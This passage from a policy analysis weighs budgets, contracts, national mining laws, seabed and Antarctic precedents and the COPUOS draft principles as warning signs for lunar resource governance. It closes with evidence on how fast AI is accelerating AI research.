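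The signed contracts are smaller and more informative. In May NASA ordered two rovers for $439 million, according to Payload's *NASA Awards LTV, Lunar Transport Contracts*. In June it ordered four landings for about $590 million, according to MeriTalk. Osmonbekov reports that three companies were awarded another $1.3 billion in November for work that includes testing communications, moving cargo and surveying the surface with drones. Blue Origin also has a contract to deliver the rovers, but its first stage, worth $188 million, covers only design and early purchases, according to ISS Tracker's *NASA selects four companies for initial moon base awards*. NASA can decline the landings themselves, which are options worth $280 million.

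Very little of this money is for industry. The 2027 request includes $624 million for the base, according to GovCIO Media's *NASA Sees Industry Opportunity in Proposed Budget Cuts*, about 7% as much as the request for Artemis. Payload's *Space Nuclear Execs Cheer the FY27 Budget Proposal* lists four budget lines relevant to nuclear power, totaling $730 million, but the largest is for Mars technology in general. Resource extraction comes in the last phase, which FLYING dates to 2033–2036. Until then, NASA mainly plans to prospect. NASA's long-term aims are more industrial than its budget. *Lunar Innovation Park*, a paper that NASA hosts, expects much of the lunar economy to come from processing local material on a large scale and selling the products.

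### How hard each commitment is to reverse

| Commitment | Example | What it takes to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | The $30 billion base plan | Another announcement |
| Authorization (a law that approves a programme without funding it) | Acts of 2005 and 2008 backing an earlier return to the Moon | Congress declines to fund it |
| Appropriation (a law that provides money) | $7.8 billion for Artemis in 2026 | A new law, or permission to use the money elsewhere |
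| Signed contract | The $439 million rover order | Termination payments and a fight with the contractor |
| Delivered hardware | A finished rover | Writing off what it cost |

The Gateway, a small space station that NASA planned to put in orbit around the Moon, had reached all five stages. In 2025 the White House proposed to end it, but Congress gave it $2.6 billion over three years in a special budget law. Contractors had built the shell of its first living quarters by early 2026, when NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, decided to cancel the station to concentrate on the surface base. *Trump FY2027 NASA Budget Supports Moon Missions, But Cuts Everything Else* reports that the White House now wants to let NASA work with Congress to redirect the money, including to the base.

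So an appropriation can be good evidence that a government will spend money on lunar programmes but poor evidence of what the money will buy. Constellation, the programme Congress endorsed in 2005 and 2008, had a similar end. The United States spent about $9 billion on it before President Obama cancelled it in 2010. Congress then told NASA to build a new heavy rocket, using existing contracts where practicable. Constellation's crew capsule, Orion, was kept and later carried the Artemis II crew round the Moon. The contractors kept much of their work even though the plan for a lunar base had been dropped.

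Finished hardware does better, though sometimes only after a delay. NASA cancelled its ice-prospecting rover VIPER in 2024, after spending about $450 million and assembling it. NASA could not find anyone to take over the rover on acceptable terms, and in 2025 it hired Blue Origin to deliver it to the Moon. Signed contracts cover about 8% of the American base's advertised $30 billion, and no industrial equipment has been delivered.

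### China and the smaller programmes

China publishes no itemised budget for its lunar programme. Outside estimates put its total government space spending in 2024 at around $20 billion, a quarter of the American figure, but both totals include military programmes, and a dollar buys more engineering in China. Hardware tests are better evidence of China's commitment to the programme. In 2025 it tested a crewed lunar lander in a landing and take-off rig and fired the first stage of the rocket meant to launch it. Since 2023 it has kept the same target of a first crewed landing before 2030.

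The International Lunar Research Station, which China leads with Russia, is the main rival to NASA's base. The two countries plan to build a basic version near the lunar south pole by 2035 and an extended network by about 2050. More than a dozen countries and organisations have joined, but most contribute little money.

| Programme | Public money | Main dates | Power, mining or manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
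| United States | $7.8 billion for Artemis in fiscal 2026 | Crewed landing in 2028, first base infrastructure from 2029 | Reactor by 2030, extraction in 2033–2036 |
| China and Russia | Not itemised | Crewed landing before 2030, basic station by 2035 | Chang'e-8 tests around 2029, Russian power plant by 2036 |
| European Space Agency | About €3 billion for all exploration over three years | First cargo lander around 2030 | Research and small demonstrations |
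| Japan | ¥1 trillion over ten years for companies in all space fields | Pressurised rover in the 2030s | Search for polar water with India |
| India | ₹21 billion for a sample-return mission | Sample return around 2028, crewed landing by 2040 | Prospecting |
| Luxembourg | €200 million promised in 2016 | No national lunar mission | The whole sum is for space resources |
| United Arab Emirates | 3 billion dirhams (about $820 million) for a general space fund | Asteroid mission to launch in 2028 | Study of asteroid composition |

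European funding is harder to reverse than American funding because member states commit it for three years at a time. The European Space Agency has also signed an €862 million contract for its cargo lander, Argonaut, which should carry 1.5 tonnes to the lunar surface per flight. Argonaut would let Europe deliver its own equipment to the Moon, but not its own astronauts.

Luxembourg has the clearest interest in mining but the least money. It put about €12 million into Planetary Resources and lost it, then set up a research centre for space resources. Its budget is almost irrelevant as a warning sign, because Luxembourg matters to an agreement for its laws and companies.

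The United Arab Emirates had promised an airlock for the Gateway, and Europe, Japan and Canada were building other parts. All of them learned that an American cancellation can strand an ally's investment, which gives them a reason to prefer binding rules to a place in another country's programme.

### Whether spending makes a deal harder

Once a ministry has staff, a budget and a site on the Moon, it will resist rules that threaten them. Contractors will support it, but Constellation suggests that they care more about having the work than about its goal. Companies that build landers for a fee can accept almost any rule on who owns the ice, unlike companies that have put their own money into a plant beside it. Ownership of equipment on the Moon should therefore predict future opposition better than the total budget does.

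Spending can also provoke rivals. The Senate Appropriations Committee justifies NASA's funding as a way to win "the race against China to the Moon". Smith reports that the White House wants Americans to land in 2028, before the Chinese arrive and before President Trump leaves office. In 2025 NASA's acting administrator, Sean Duffy, ordered faster work on a lunar reactor and warned that the first country to have one might declare a "keep-out zone" around it. So far the United States seems to be reacting more strongly than China, which has kept its 2030 landing target and accepted a delay of at least a year to Chang'e-7.

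But investment also gives states something to protect. American and Chinese planners both want the south pole, and a lander's exhaust can blast dust at a neighbour's equipment from kilometres away. Suppose a state has $10 billion of equipment there and a 2% chance each year of losing it to somebody else's landing or other interference. A rule that removed this danger would save the state an expected $200 million a year. A rule that made it share a tenth of its mining revenue would cost it nothing until it began mining, and would cost more than the first rule saved only once revenue passed $2 billion a year.

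A package that combined protection with sharing would therefore appeal most to a state that had built a great deal but sold very little. On NASA's schedule, a state would be in that position from about 2029 to 2033. The numbers are only illustrative, and governments would begin to resist sharing before the revenue arrived because they look ahead. Still, an agreement may become easier to reach after the first billions are spent on a base, and harder once the first plant is profitable.

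Contract terms offer some evidence about which effect is stronger. In its *Moon Base Architecture Users Guide* (2026), NASA expects foreign partners to supply parts of the base and calls for common standards for power, docking and communications. That would tie the partners together, as ground stations did under Intelsat. Novaspace, however, reports that a draft rule would raise the domestic content NASA requires in landers from 65% to 75% by 2029. NASA's call for lunar payloads also excluded foreign entities with bilateral ties to China. These restrictions suggest an American bloc that relies less on its allies and does not rely on China.

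The negotiating positions of countries with growing lunar budgets would be stronger evidence. If their delegations propose landing distances, advance notice and mutual recognition of title, spending is keeping the window open. If they stop sending proposals, or insist that each state judge its own operations, it is probably closing. Another indicator is whether a rise in one country's lunar budget leads to a rise in another's within a year or two, though China's secrecy makes that comparison difficult.

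### Reactors, patrols and purchases

A power plant is a better sign of industrial intent than a habitat, because refining takes far more electricity than keeping a few people alive. An earlier NASA design aimed for 40 kW. Duffy's order raised the target to at least 100 kW, and Isaacman told Congress that NASA would deliver a reactor to the Moon by 2030. In December 2025, Russia's space agency signed a contract for a lunar power plant by 2036 to supply the station it is planning with China.

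A 100 kW reactor could run Metzger and colleagues' entire 7.7-tonne seed factory with power to spare, at the 8 kW per tonne they assumed. If making oxygen on the Moon took as much energy as MOXIE used on Mars, about 25 kWh per kilogram, the same reactor could make 35 tonnes a year. A first reactor of this size would be ambiguous evidence of plans for industry, since a crewed base also needs power through the lunar night. An order for several reactors, or for one of a megawatt or more, would be hard to explain without such plans.

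Novaspace cites NASA projections of about 60 tonnes of base cargo landed between 2029 and 2033 and another 150 tonnes by 2036. Metzger's plan for a complete seed factory needs 12 to 41 tonnes, so NASA could land one with a fifth of that cargo or less. The decision would appear in the cargo list even if NASA's total budget stayed the same.

Military spending near the Moon is still small. In 2022 the US Air Force Research Laboratory awarded $72 million for Oracle, a spacecraft to track objects in the region between Earth and the Moon. The Pentagon's research agency had a much larger project with NASA, a nuclear rocket for moving quickly through that region, under a contract worth up to $499 million, but it was cancelled in 2025. Smith reports that the White House asked for the next stopgap funding law to include $5 billion for Golden Dome, a missile defence system unrelated to lunar resources.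 A rise in total military space spending is therefore almost useless as a sign that the window for agreements is closing.

Surveillance can help or harm an agreement, because the satellites a government could use to guard its mine could also verify that others were keeping to the rules. A standing order to protect a particular company's site would be more worrying than any sensor, because it would turn a commercial claim into a military commitment. The Outer Space Treaty bans military bases on the Moon but regulates armed spacecraft passing overhead much less.

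State purchases of lunar material could show that a market was forming. NASA's four regolith contracts of 2020 did not, since their prices ranged from $1 to $15,000 and their purpose was to set a legal precedent. By mid-2025 two crashes, a bankruptcy and a toppled lander had prevented all four deliveries. The US Department of Energy came closer to a commercial purchase in 2025, when it agreed to buy three litres of lunar helium-3 from Interlune by 2029 at about the market price. Three litres weigh about 0.4 grams. If regolith contains ten parts per billion of helium-3, Interlune would have to process 40 tonnes of it to fill the order, more than all lunar missions combined have collected so far.

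An order for tonnes of oxygen delivered at the lunar pole, with a penalty for failure, would be much stronger evidence than either, because the buyer would have designed a mission around local supply. Isaacman has promised to send "demand signals" for landers and rovers, but NASA has not made a comparable promise to buy what a lunar mine produces.

### Budgets ahead of hardware, or behind it

In a slow takeoff, public spending should come well before industry. If NASA kept to its schedule, extraction would begin seven to ten years after the 2026 contracts. That would be ample time for a treaty like the Outer Space Treaty, and perhaps enough to get one as complex as the Law of the Sea signed. Delays would allow more time. Novaspace finds that missions in NASA's first delivery programme ran 14 months late on average. Only four had launched since 2024, and one had achieved all its aims.

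However, announcements made this far ahead have a poor record. American presidents announced a return to the Moon in 1989, 2004 and 2017, but no American had landed there again by December 2026. Governments that had called a conference in response to the 1989 or 2004 announcement would have done so more than 20 years too early.

Waiting for signed contracts avoids most of these false alarms but shortens the warning by several years. In June 2026, NASA ordered landings for late 2028, about two and a half years ahead, or roughly three and a half with the usual delay. If it ordered an oxygen plant with the same lead time, negotiators could finish a treaty that took as long as the Antarctic Treaty, but they could finish one that took as long as the Outer Space Treaty only if the plant were late.

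In a fast takeoff, annual budgets would lag behind events. The White House released its 2027 request on 3 April 2026, and eight months later Congress had not passed a budget. A factory that doubled every month would grow 256-fold in that time. A government that realised how fast things were moving would have to take money from elsewhere, most likely from defence. The two appropriations committees have approved $1.072 trillion for the Pentagon in 2027. Moving 1% of that would provide more than a full year of spending on Artemis, and part of the money could be spent secretly.

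Sudden requests for money do not always mean the window is closing. On 23 November the White House asked Congress for an extra $2 billion for Artemis, a quarter of the programme's annual budget, in the next stopgap law. Smith quotes the reasons given, which include faster production of space suits, thrusters and habitats to meet the schedule. Those purchases are for a crewed landing by a political deadline. A request of the same size for excavators, refineries and reactors, with no crewed mission to explain them, would be a serious warning.

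Private capital can move faster than public funding. SpaceX went public in June at a value of $1.77 trillion, according to Osmonbekov. Selling new shares worth less than 2% of that would raise as much as NASA expects to spend on its base over a decade. SpaceX's 2025 capital expenditures exceeded the White House's 2027 budget request for all of NASA. If a company with these resources concluded that AI had made a lunar factory practical, it could order the equipment within weeks, and the first public record of the order might be a quarterly report.

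## National mining laws passed while talks continue

Since 2015 the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed laws that let companies own space resources. Such laws tend to come before mines because a company needs a government to recognise its title before it can sell what it mines or borrow against it. Governments also publish their laws, whereas companies can order mining equipment in private. In 2025 delegates at COPUOS still interpreted the Outer Space Treaty's application to lunar extraction differently, according to the National Space Society's *NSS COPUOS 2025 Report* (2025).

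A new national mining law may not bring negotiations closer to their end. Nobody has mined in space, so there is no experience there to check this against. The deep seabed has a longer record. Like space, it lies outside every state's territory, and the United States passed a law to mine it in the middle of treaty talks.

### Fifty years of imminent seabed mining

Polymetallic nodules are potato-sized lumps rich in manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt that lie on parts of the Pacific floor four to six kilometres down. In the 1970s companies and diplomats thought commercial mining was only years away. The American firm Deepsea Ventures claimed exclusive rights to a Pacific site in 1974, but the State Department declined to recognise the claim. In 1978 a consortium brought up about 800 tonnes of nodules in a test. One of the most impressive signs that mining was near was the *Glomar Explorer*,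 a huge ship that Howard Hughes had supposedly built to collect nodules, but the CIA was actually using it to raise a sunken Soviet submarine.

| Date | Event | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| June 1980 | The United States passes a seabed mining law | Talks continue, and states adopt a convention in 1982 |
| April 1982 | The United States votes against the Law of the Sea Convention | It returns to the negotiations in the early 1990s |
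| 1984 | The United States issues four exploration licences | No commercial mining in the next forty years |
| July 1994 | States rewrite the convention's mining rules | Most industrial countries join, but not the United States |
| June 2021 | Nauru starts a two-year deadline for a mining code | The deadline passes in July 2023 without one |
| April 2025 | President Trump orders faster permits under the 1980 law | A company applies five days later |

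In the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, Congress disclaimed any sovereignty over the seabed but offered American companies licences to explore it and permits to mine it. Congress meant the scheme to be interim, and it barred commercial mining before 1988 to leave time for a treaty. A licence was exclusive only against other Americans and companies from "reciprocating" states, which had compatible laws and agreed to respect each other's licences. West Germany, Britain, France, Japan and Italy had all passed seabed mining laws by 1985.

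The 1982 convention declared the seabed the common heritage of mankind and put mining under a new International Seabed Authority. Companies would have had to transfer technology to the Authority's own mining enterprise and accept limits on production. President Reagan refused to sign, mainly because of these rules.

By 1990 no one was close to mining the deep seabed. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea was nearing the sixty ratifications it needed to enter into force, but most of the countries able to mine had not ratified it. The UN Secretary-General opened informal talks, and after four years states agreed to drop compulsory technology transfer and production limits. They also guaranteed the United States a seat on the council of the International Seabed Authority if it joined. The United States signed the new agreement, but the Senate has never approved the convention.

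The American law did not end the negotiations. It probably helped change the terms by giving mining companies an alternative to the treaty. That alternative was weak while mining was unprofitable, so neither side could ignore the other for long. A delay in the mining technology gave diplomats time to revise the failed deal.

The 1994 agreement also contained the provision that Nauru used in 2021. It lets a state that sponsors a mining company demand that the Authority finish its mining regulations within two years. If the Authority misses the deadline, it must still consider the company's application. Nauru was sponsoring a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that gained from putting pressure on the Authority. The deadline passed in July 2023. Members disagreed about what the provision then required of them, and the company did not get a contract to mine.

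In March 2025 The Metals Company announced that it would instead apply under the 1980 American law, and on 24 April Trump ordered officials to speed up such applications. The company applied on 29 April for an area that included ground it was already exploring under its contract with the Authority. In January 2026 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which handles these permits, merged the reviews for exploration and mining into one.

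The signs of the April 2025 order appeared at very different times. The law came 45 years before the order, far too early to show when anyone would use it. Nauru gave notice 3.8 years before. The company ran its large trial, which brought up about 3,000 tonnes of nodules, in late 2022, some two and a half years before the order, and made its announcement only four weeks before. Nauru's notice left the Authority's members more time than states had needed to negotiate the Outer Space Treaty, and they already had a draft to work from. They still did not finish, because they disagreed about royalties, environmental rules and whether mining should happen at all.

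Talks continued after the order. The Authority's council met in July 2025, adjourned without a code and carried its draft over into 2026. Nearly forty states now wanted a pause or a ban, and the council asked for an inquiry into whether contractors were meeting their obligations. The order reduced what a finished code could achieve, because at least one company could bypass the code. But the convention forbids its roughly 170 parties to recognise seabed rights acquired outside its rules, so a miner with an American permit may have trouble finding smelters, customers and insurers abroad.

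### Antarctica, where nobody was ready to mine

States did better and moved faster in Antarctica. In 1977 the countries that run the Antarctic Treaty agreed not to explore for minerals while they negotiated. Formal talks began in 1982, and in June 1988 the countries adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions.

The Antarctic minerals convention never came into force. Australia and France refused to sign it in 1989, after two accidents that year had turned public opinion against mining. An Argentine supply ship sank off the Antarctic Peninsula, and the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska. The governments started again, and in October 1991, about two and a half years after Australia's refusal, they signed a protocol that bans all mineral activity except scientific research. It took effect in January 1998. From 2048 any of the Antarctic Treaty's voting members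 can request a conference to review the protocol, but the ban can be lifted only if binding rules on mining replace it.

The governments could reverse themselves so quickly because no company had a mine to lose. Nobody knew of a deposit worth the cost of working under moving ice, so the governments gave up little by banning mining. The convention took six years to negotiate and collapsed within a year or so, which suggests that early agreements are fragile. Those six years were still useful, because the voluntary restraint of 1977 kept anyone from acquiring a mine in the meantime, and the diplomats who drafted the ban already knew one another's positions.

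A similar ban on lunar mining would be harder to get. Nobody needs Antarctic minerals to work in Antarctica, but NASA and China both want lunar ice partly to supply their own missions. A temporary restraint on selling resources or closing off sites, with an exception for a mission's own use, would be closer to the 1977 precedent. States would also give up the least if they agreed to it before the bases now in government budgets begin extraction.

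### What the space mining laws grant

The four countries' laws all deal with material after someone has extracted it. None gives a company title to the ground or an exclusive claim to a deposit.

| Country and year | What the miner can own | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2015 | Whatever a citizen obtains, with the right to use, transport and sell it | Compliance with American law and treaty obligations |
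| Luxembourg, 2017 | Space resources in general, which the law declares "capable of being owned" | Ministers must authorise the company and its mission |
| United Arab Emirates, 2019 | Resources acquired or traded under a permit | The cabinet sets the terms |
| Japan, 2021 | What a company mines under an approved plan, once it takes possession | A permit, with key details of the plan normally made public |

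Congress also declared in the 2015 law that the United States was not claiming sovereignty or exclusive rights over any celestial body. It had used similar language about the seabed in a 1980 law. Unlike that law, the 2015 law created no system of licences for particular sites.

The American law has so far been a poor indicator of imminent mining. Planetary Resources, one of the firms that lobbied for it, never reached an asteroid. Japan used its law in 2022 to let the Tokyo company ispace collect lunar soil and sell it to NASA, but the lander crashed the following April. The permission covered a small sale and did not bar others from the site.

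The laws have probably mattered more for what other states came to accept. *Can National Laws on Space Resources Serve as Evidence of Customary International Law?* (Ünüvar, 2022) describes a three-step cycle. International law supplies vague principles, national laws give them a specific meaning, and governments then take that meaning back to the international level to make it legitimate. If this is right, the passage of a law is an early sign of what its sponsors will propose abroad. The next sign is the same wording in documents that other countries have signed.

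### Safety zones and a shrinking Moon Agreement

That wording reached other countries through the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for civil space exploration. In April 2020 Trump signed an order stating that the United States did not view outer space as a global commons. Six months later eight countries signed the Accords, under which extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". At least sixty countries have now signed, but China and Russia have not.

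The number of signatories is a poor measure of how much the Accords settle. The first nineteen countries to sign accounted for 89% of the objects launched into space in 2021, largely because the United States was one of them. Forty more countries have since signed, which changed the launch share little, but China, which is also planning a polar base, has not. Dede (2025), in *Toward an equitable governance of space resources*, notes that the Accords lack universal acceptance and expects norms to form piecemeal, with a single binding regime unlikely soon.

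The Accords' most important provision for mining is the safety zone, an area around an operation where someone else's activity could cause harmful interference. The operator should announce the zone, give reasons for its size, adjust it as the work changes and end it when the work ends. Other signatories agree to give notice and coordinate before they operate there. They keep their right of access, and the zone does not give the operator title to the area.

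A safety zone with a radius of 2 km would take up less than 4% of Shackleton crater, which is about 21 km across, while one with a radius of 10 km would take up 91%. An engineer worried about dust from landers could defend either radius, depending on the equipment at risk. If a zone lasts as long as the operation it protects, one around a working mine would last for decades. Critics therefore have reason to suspect that safety zones are a way to claim territory without saying so. Defenders reply, correctly, that landing without any such coordination would endanger everyone nearby.

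The Moon Agreement, by contrast, treats lunar resources as the common heritage of mankind and obliges its parties to set up an international regime when exploitation "is about to become feasible". It doesn't specify who decides when that is. Saudi Arabia, which had signed the Artemis Accords in 2022, gave notice in January 2023 that it was leaving the Moon Agreement. Its withdrawal, the first by any party, took effect a year later and left 17 parties.

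Saudi Arabia's withdrawal from the Moon Agreement changes little in practice, because the major space powers are not parties to it. The withdrawal is better evidence of the country's preferences, since Saudi Arabia could have remained a member by doing nothing. Australia, the Netherlands and Mexico belong to the Moon Agreement and have also signed the Accords. If they left the Agreement, it would lose some of the few members that could explain its common-heritage approach to Washington. That would be a more serious sign than new signatures on the Accords.

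### The September 2026 draft

In September 2026 the COPUOS working group on space resources published a consolidated draft of its recommended principles. Earlier drafts had many competing phrases in brackets, but this one selects, merges or removes many of the alternatives (Ünüvar, 2026, *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*). States can still revise it. The principles would not be binding, but Ünüvar thinks they may well become the foundations of international law on space resources.

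The consolidated text had to reconcile the proposals in the 2025 drafts. Freeland and Ahmed sorted these proposals in *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (July 2025) by whether the group seemed to share a general understanding of them. Delegations broadly agreed that states are free to conduct space resource activities, must preserve access to all areas and must not appropriate territory. They also broadly agreed that states should share information, consult when another state fears interference, and authorise and supervise their companies. But they had not settled whether states "shall" or "should" follow the principles.

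The most contested sentence was the Artemis Accords' clause that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation." In October 2025 it was still on the list of proposals without a common understanding. But delegates had provisionally added similar wording to the main text in September, according to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025). This advocacy group wants the clause adopted to reassure investors. Congress wrote the idea into law in 2015, and it reached the Accords in 2020 and a UN draft in 2025, much as Ünüvar's cycle predicts.

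Agreement on that sentence would be a weaker signal than it appears, because "inherently" leaves open whether some extraction does amount to appropriation. An example might be one operator mining all the accessible ice in a crater and keeping everyone else out. Both the United States and its critics could sign, since American companies could mine and the critics could still object to a particular mine. They would not have to decide which extraction counts as appropriation until the first real case.

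Provisions that would burden miners are more revealing. Under the July 2025 text, states would restore mined areas to their original condition as far as practicable and give priority to scientific missions. Other proposals went further but had less support. They included consulting affected states before work starts, avoiding the depletion of a deposit, exploring ways to share benefits, and considering an international body to check compliance. If the final principles keep even the duty to restore mined areas, the leading states will have accepted a real burden, though only in writing. The principles will mainly confirm the position of whoever arrives first if they still permit extraction but drop all the provisions that burden miners.

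One bracketed phrase in the draft's definition of space resources would exclude satellite orbits, radio spectrum and solar energy. The principles would then not cover orbital data centres or a swarm of solar collectors, which could become the most valuable uses of space long before lunar mining does. States could reach consensus on ice and metal and still leave most of the future value of space without rules. The draft lets states review and amend the principles as activities develop, which partly addresses the concern about fixing rules too early.

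The working group aims for consensus by 2027, its chair reported in April in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. The General Assembly could then adopt the text as a resolution, according to *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, a page from UNOOSA, the UN office that supports the committee. In an encouraging precedent, the UN's non-binding 1963 declaration led to the Outer Space Treaty in 3.1 years. If states adopted the principles at the end of 2027 and then moved at the same speed, they would sign a treaty in early 2031, about two years before NASA plans to begin extraction.

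Opinio Juris' *Space Resource Discussions in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2021) reports that the United States saw "neither a need nor a practical basis" for a comprehensive international regime. In a 2026 statement recorded in United Nations transcripts, the United States called the current legal framework effective and ruled out any need for further binding agreements, but offered to discuss non-binding principles. Its position has barely changed in five years. This suggests that a treaty was already unlikely and that non-binding rules have a better chance, but it is not evidence that the window has recently begun to close.

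Trouble elsewhere in COPUOS can also give a false alarm about the space resource talks, because the committee works by consensus and will deadlock over matters unrelated to them. *COPUOS at a turning point* (Martinez, 2026) recounts how the June 2026 session ended without an agreed report or an agenda for 2027. One dispute was over the term "developing countries", which the United States had rejected earlier in the year and which China and several others insisted on keeping. Three months later, the working group published its tidiest draft yet.

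### Events that would count for more

No state has issued an exclusive licence for a lunar or asteroid site. The first would matter more than another ownership law because it would name a location, keep the issuing state's other companies away from it and give one firm something to sell or borrow against. The four American seabed licences of 1984 show that such a licence can go unused for decades, so it would be a stronger signal if the holder had also paid for a launch and ordered equipment.

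Exclusive licences can also give governments a reason to reach agreement. In the 1980s several countries' seabed claims overlapped, and in 1987 the Soviet Union and a group of Western governments settled many of the overlaps so that each could get secure title. Governments that issued overlapping lunar licences might negotiate for the same reason. A government that licensed the best site would have less reason to negotiate if no rival could reach it.

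The first disputed safety zone would test whether the Accords' wording works between states that do not trust each other. An early dispute would be the more useful warning. A protest over the zone around a lander or a small reactor could come years before any mine and leave time to agree on standard sizes, whereas most of the bargaining power would already have shifted by the time a state protested the zone around a profitable plant. A state could help keep the window for agreement open by publishing its calculations and reducing its zone. It would help close the window if it refused to explain itself or sent an armed spacecraft to enforce the boundary.

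No such dispute has occurred, but American and Chinese missions are both heading for the south pole, and an early test may come from an ordinary landing rather than a mine. China is not a party to the Accords, so it could reject a zone without breaking any promise. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty would still require both sides to consult before potentially harmful interference.

A major state leaving the talks would be the most dramatic of these events, but it might not be the most reliable sign. The United States rejected the seabed treaty in 1982 and was negotiating over it again within about a decade. An American or Chinese walkout from COPUOS would mean much more if the same government also began to issue exclusive licences, because it would then be replacing the talks rather than bargaining within them. A government could also keep attending the talks and agree to harmless principles,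 while leaving every important decision to its licensing office at home.

### Laws ahead of events, or behind them

In a slow takeoff, mining laws should show intent years in advance. NASA's schedule puts extraction in 2033 at the earliest, 18 years after the American ownership law of 2015. That is twice as long as negotiators needed to get the Law of the Sea Convention signed. But a law passed so early does not indicate when mining will start, and neither did the seabed law. Governments that treated the 2015 law as an emergency would have spent years waiting for companies that failed.

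The administrative rules that make a law usable would better indicate when the window will close. In August 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose a way of approving new kinds of space activity that no agency clearly supervises. Once the procedure was finished, companies would know where to apply, and an application for a processing plant would describe its site, equipment and schedule. Japan makes plan details public, which is especially useful to outsiders. Such an application might come two to five years before the plant started operating, which would be enough time to reach an agreement on safety zones, and perhaps one as broad as the Outer Space Treaty.

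In a fast takeoff, space mining would expand before countries passed laws about it, so the absence of new mining laws would not be reassuring. Parliaments usually take months or years to pass such laws, which is too slow to keep up with a factory that doubled every month. The factory's owner might not wait for clear title, since a company that used everything it made to expand would have nothing to sell and little need to borrow.

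Executive orders can come with much less warning than legislation. Trump issued his seabed order four weeks after The Metals Company announced its plan, and the company applied five days later. He could act that quickly because Congress had passed the underlying law 45 years before. In space, the American ownership law of 2015 is already in force, so a president who wanted to favour one company's lunar factory could order agencies to approve it at once, without debate in Congress or notice to other states. Such an order would leave negotiators weeks at best. An observer who expects a fast takeoff should therefore pay more attention to the powers presidents and ministers already hold than to bills under discussion.

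## Signs in AI and robotics that come before any in space

If AI advances fast enough, someone could land a self-expanding factory on the Moon before launch totals, budgets or mining laws gave useful warning. The causes would be on Earth. AI systems that do AI research produce better AI systems, which can design better machines. Once robots can build factories and power stations, they can expand industry enough to make rockets, reactors and lunar refineries cheaply.

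Signs in AI research should appear years before signs in space, because delays build up at each step between them. A company can give a new AI model to all its researchers as soon as training ends, but a robot factory takes at least six months to build, and a lunar machine needs a launch and a trial on the surface. Signs in AI research are also the least reliable, because any later step could fail or take decades. Governments can wait for better evidence if those steps happen slowly, but otherwise it will come too late to use.

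### How much of AI research AI can do

A good AI researcher has to choose experiments well, a skill people in the field call taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures it with eight AI research problems, in areas such as selecting training data for language models. The model under test decides which experiments to run, and a separate AI agent writes the code and reports the results. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single H100, a data-centre chip. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 24 human experts the same limits and coding agent, and compared models with the best human attempt at each problem. If a model needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40, its multiplier is 2.

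In October 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of the final result after all 40 hours had doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration, so AI's speed at reaching expert-level answers is improving much faster than its ability to surpass them.

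Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model solutions and found no newly invented components in them, but they found none in the experts' solutions either. The tasks don't include choosing which problem to work on. They also have a clear score, and in a smaller trial that withheld the scoring method, the multiplier fell by about half.

Scoring a TasteVal solution typically takes less than ten minutes, while testing a lunar excavator requires a launch. Good taste would be most useful where experiments are this expensive, because it reduces the number needed for each result. TasteVal provides no evidence on whether the skill carries over from software to machinery.

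METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic to measure how much faster the company was progressing, which a test score does not show. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI capability. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

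Epoch AI, which publishes the index, found that growth in the best score had already sped up by 90% in April 2024. If both findings hold, Anthropic is now progressing about 3.6 times as fast as the leading models did in 2022–2024. This comparison is crude because it combines one company's record with the whole industry's.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress requires speeding up researchers' labour by much more than a factor of two. AI improves through larger training runs as well as better algorithms. If algorithms supplied half of the earlier growth and training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour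 must speed up by the square of that range, or four to nine times. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that the true figure is around ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) warns that measures of speed can be inflated when people take on tasks that were not worth doing before. Anthropic also reports that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from this only that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree even with that.

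### Whether the speed-up can feed itself

AI progress can speed up without continuing to accelerate. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that for AI to keep speeding up its own development without more staff or computing power, each one-point rise on the Epoch index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual effect since coding agents appeared is 9% per point, so this feedback loop does not yet sustain itself, though it seems to be strengthening.

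According to the same paper, the computing power needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Algorithmic efficiency therefore grew about 2.5 times a year, doubling about every nine months. The figure covers only one fairly low level of performance and misses improvements that matter mainly for larger models.

Jaffe and Sherburn point out that the 9% figure does not include improvements in choosing experiments. When they add these, the loop sustains itself under most plausible values, provided that AI directs all the research and none of the budget goes to people. If a third of the budget still pays human researchers, the loop sustains itself only under optimistic assumptions. The share of research spending that goes to people may therefore be one of the most useful early signs, and Cunningham and colleagues list it among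 the figures that AI companies could reasonably publish.

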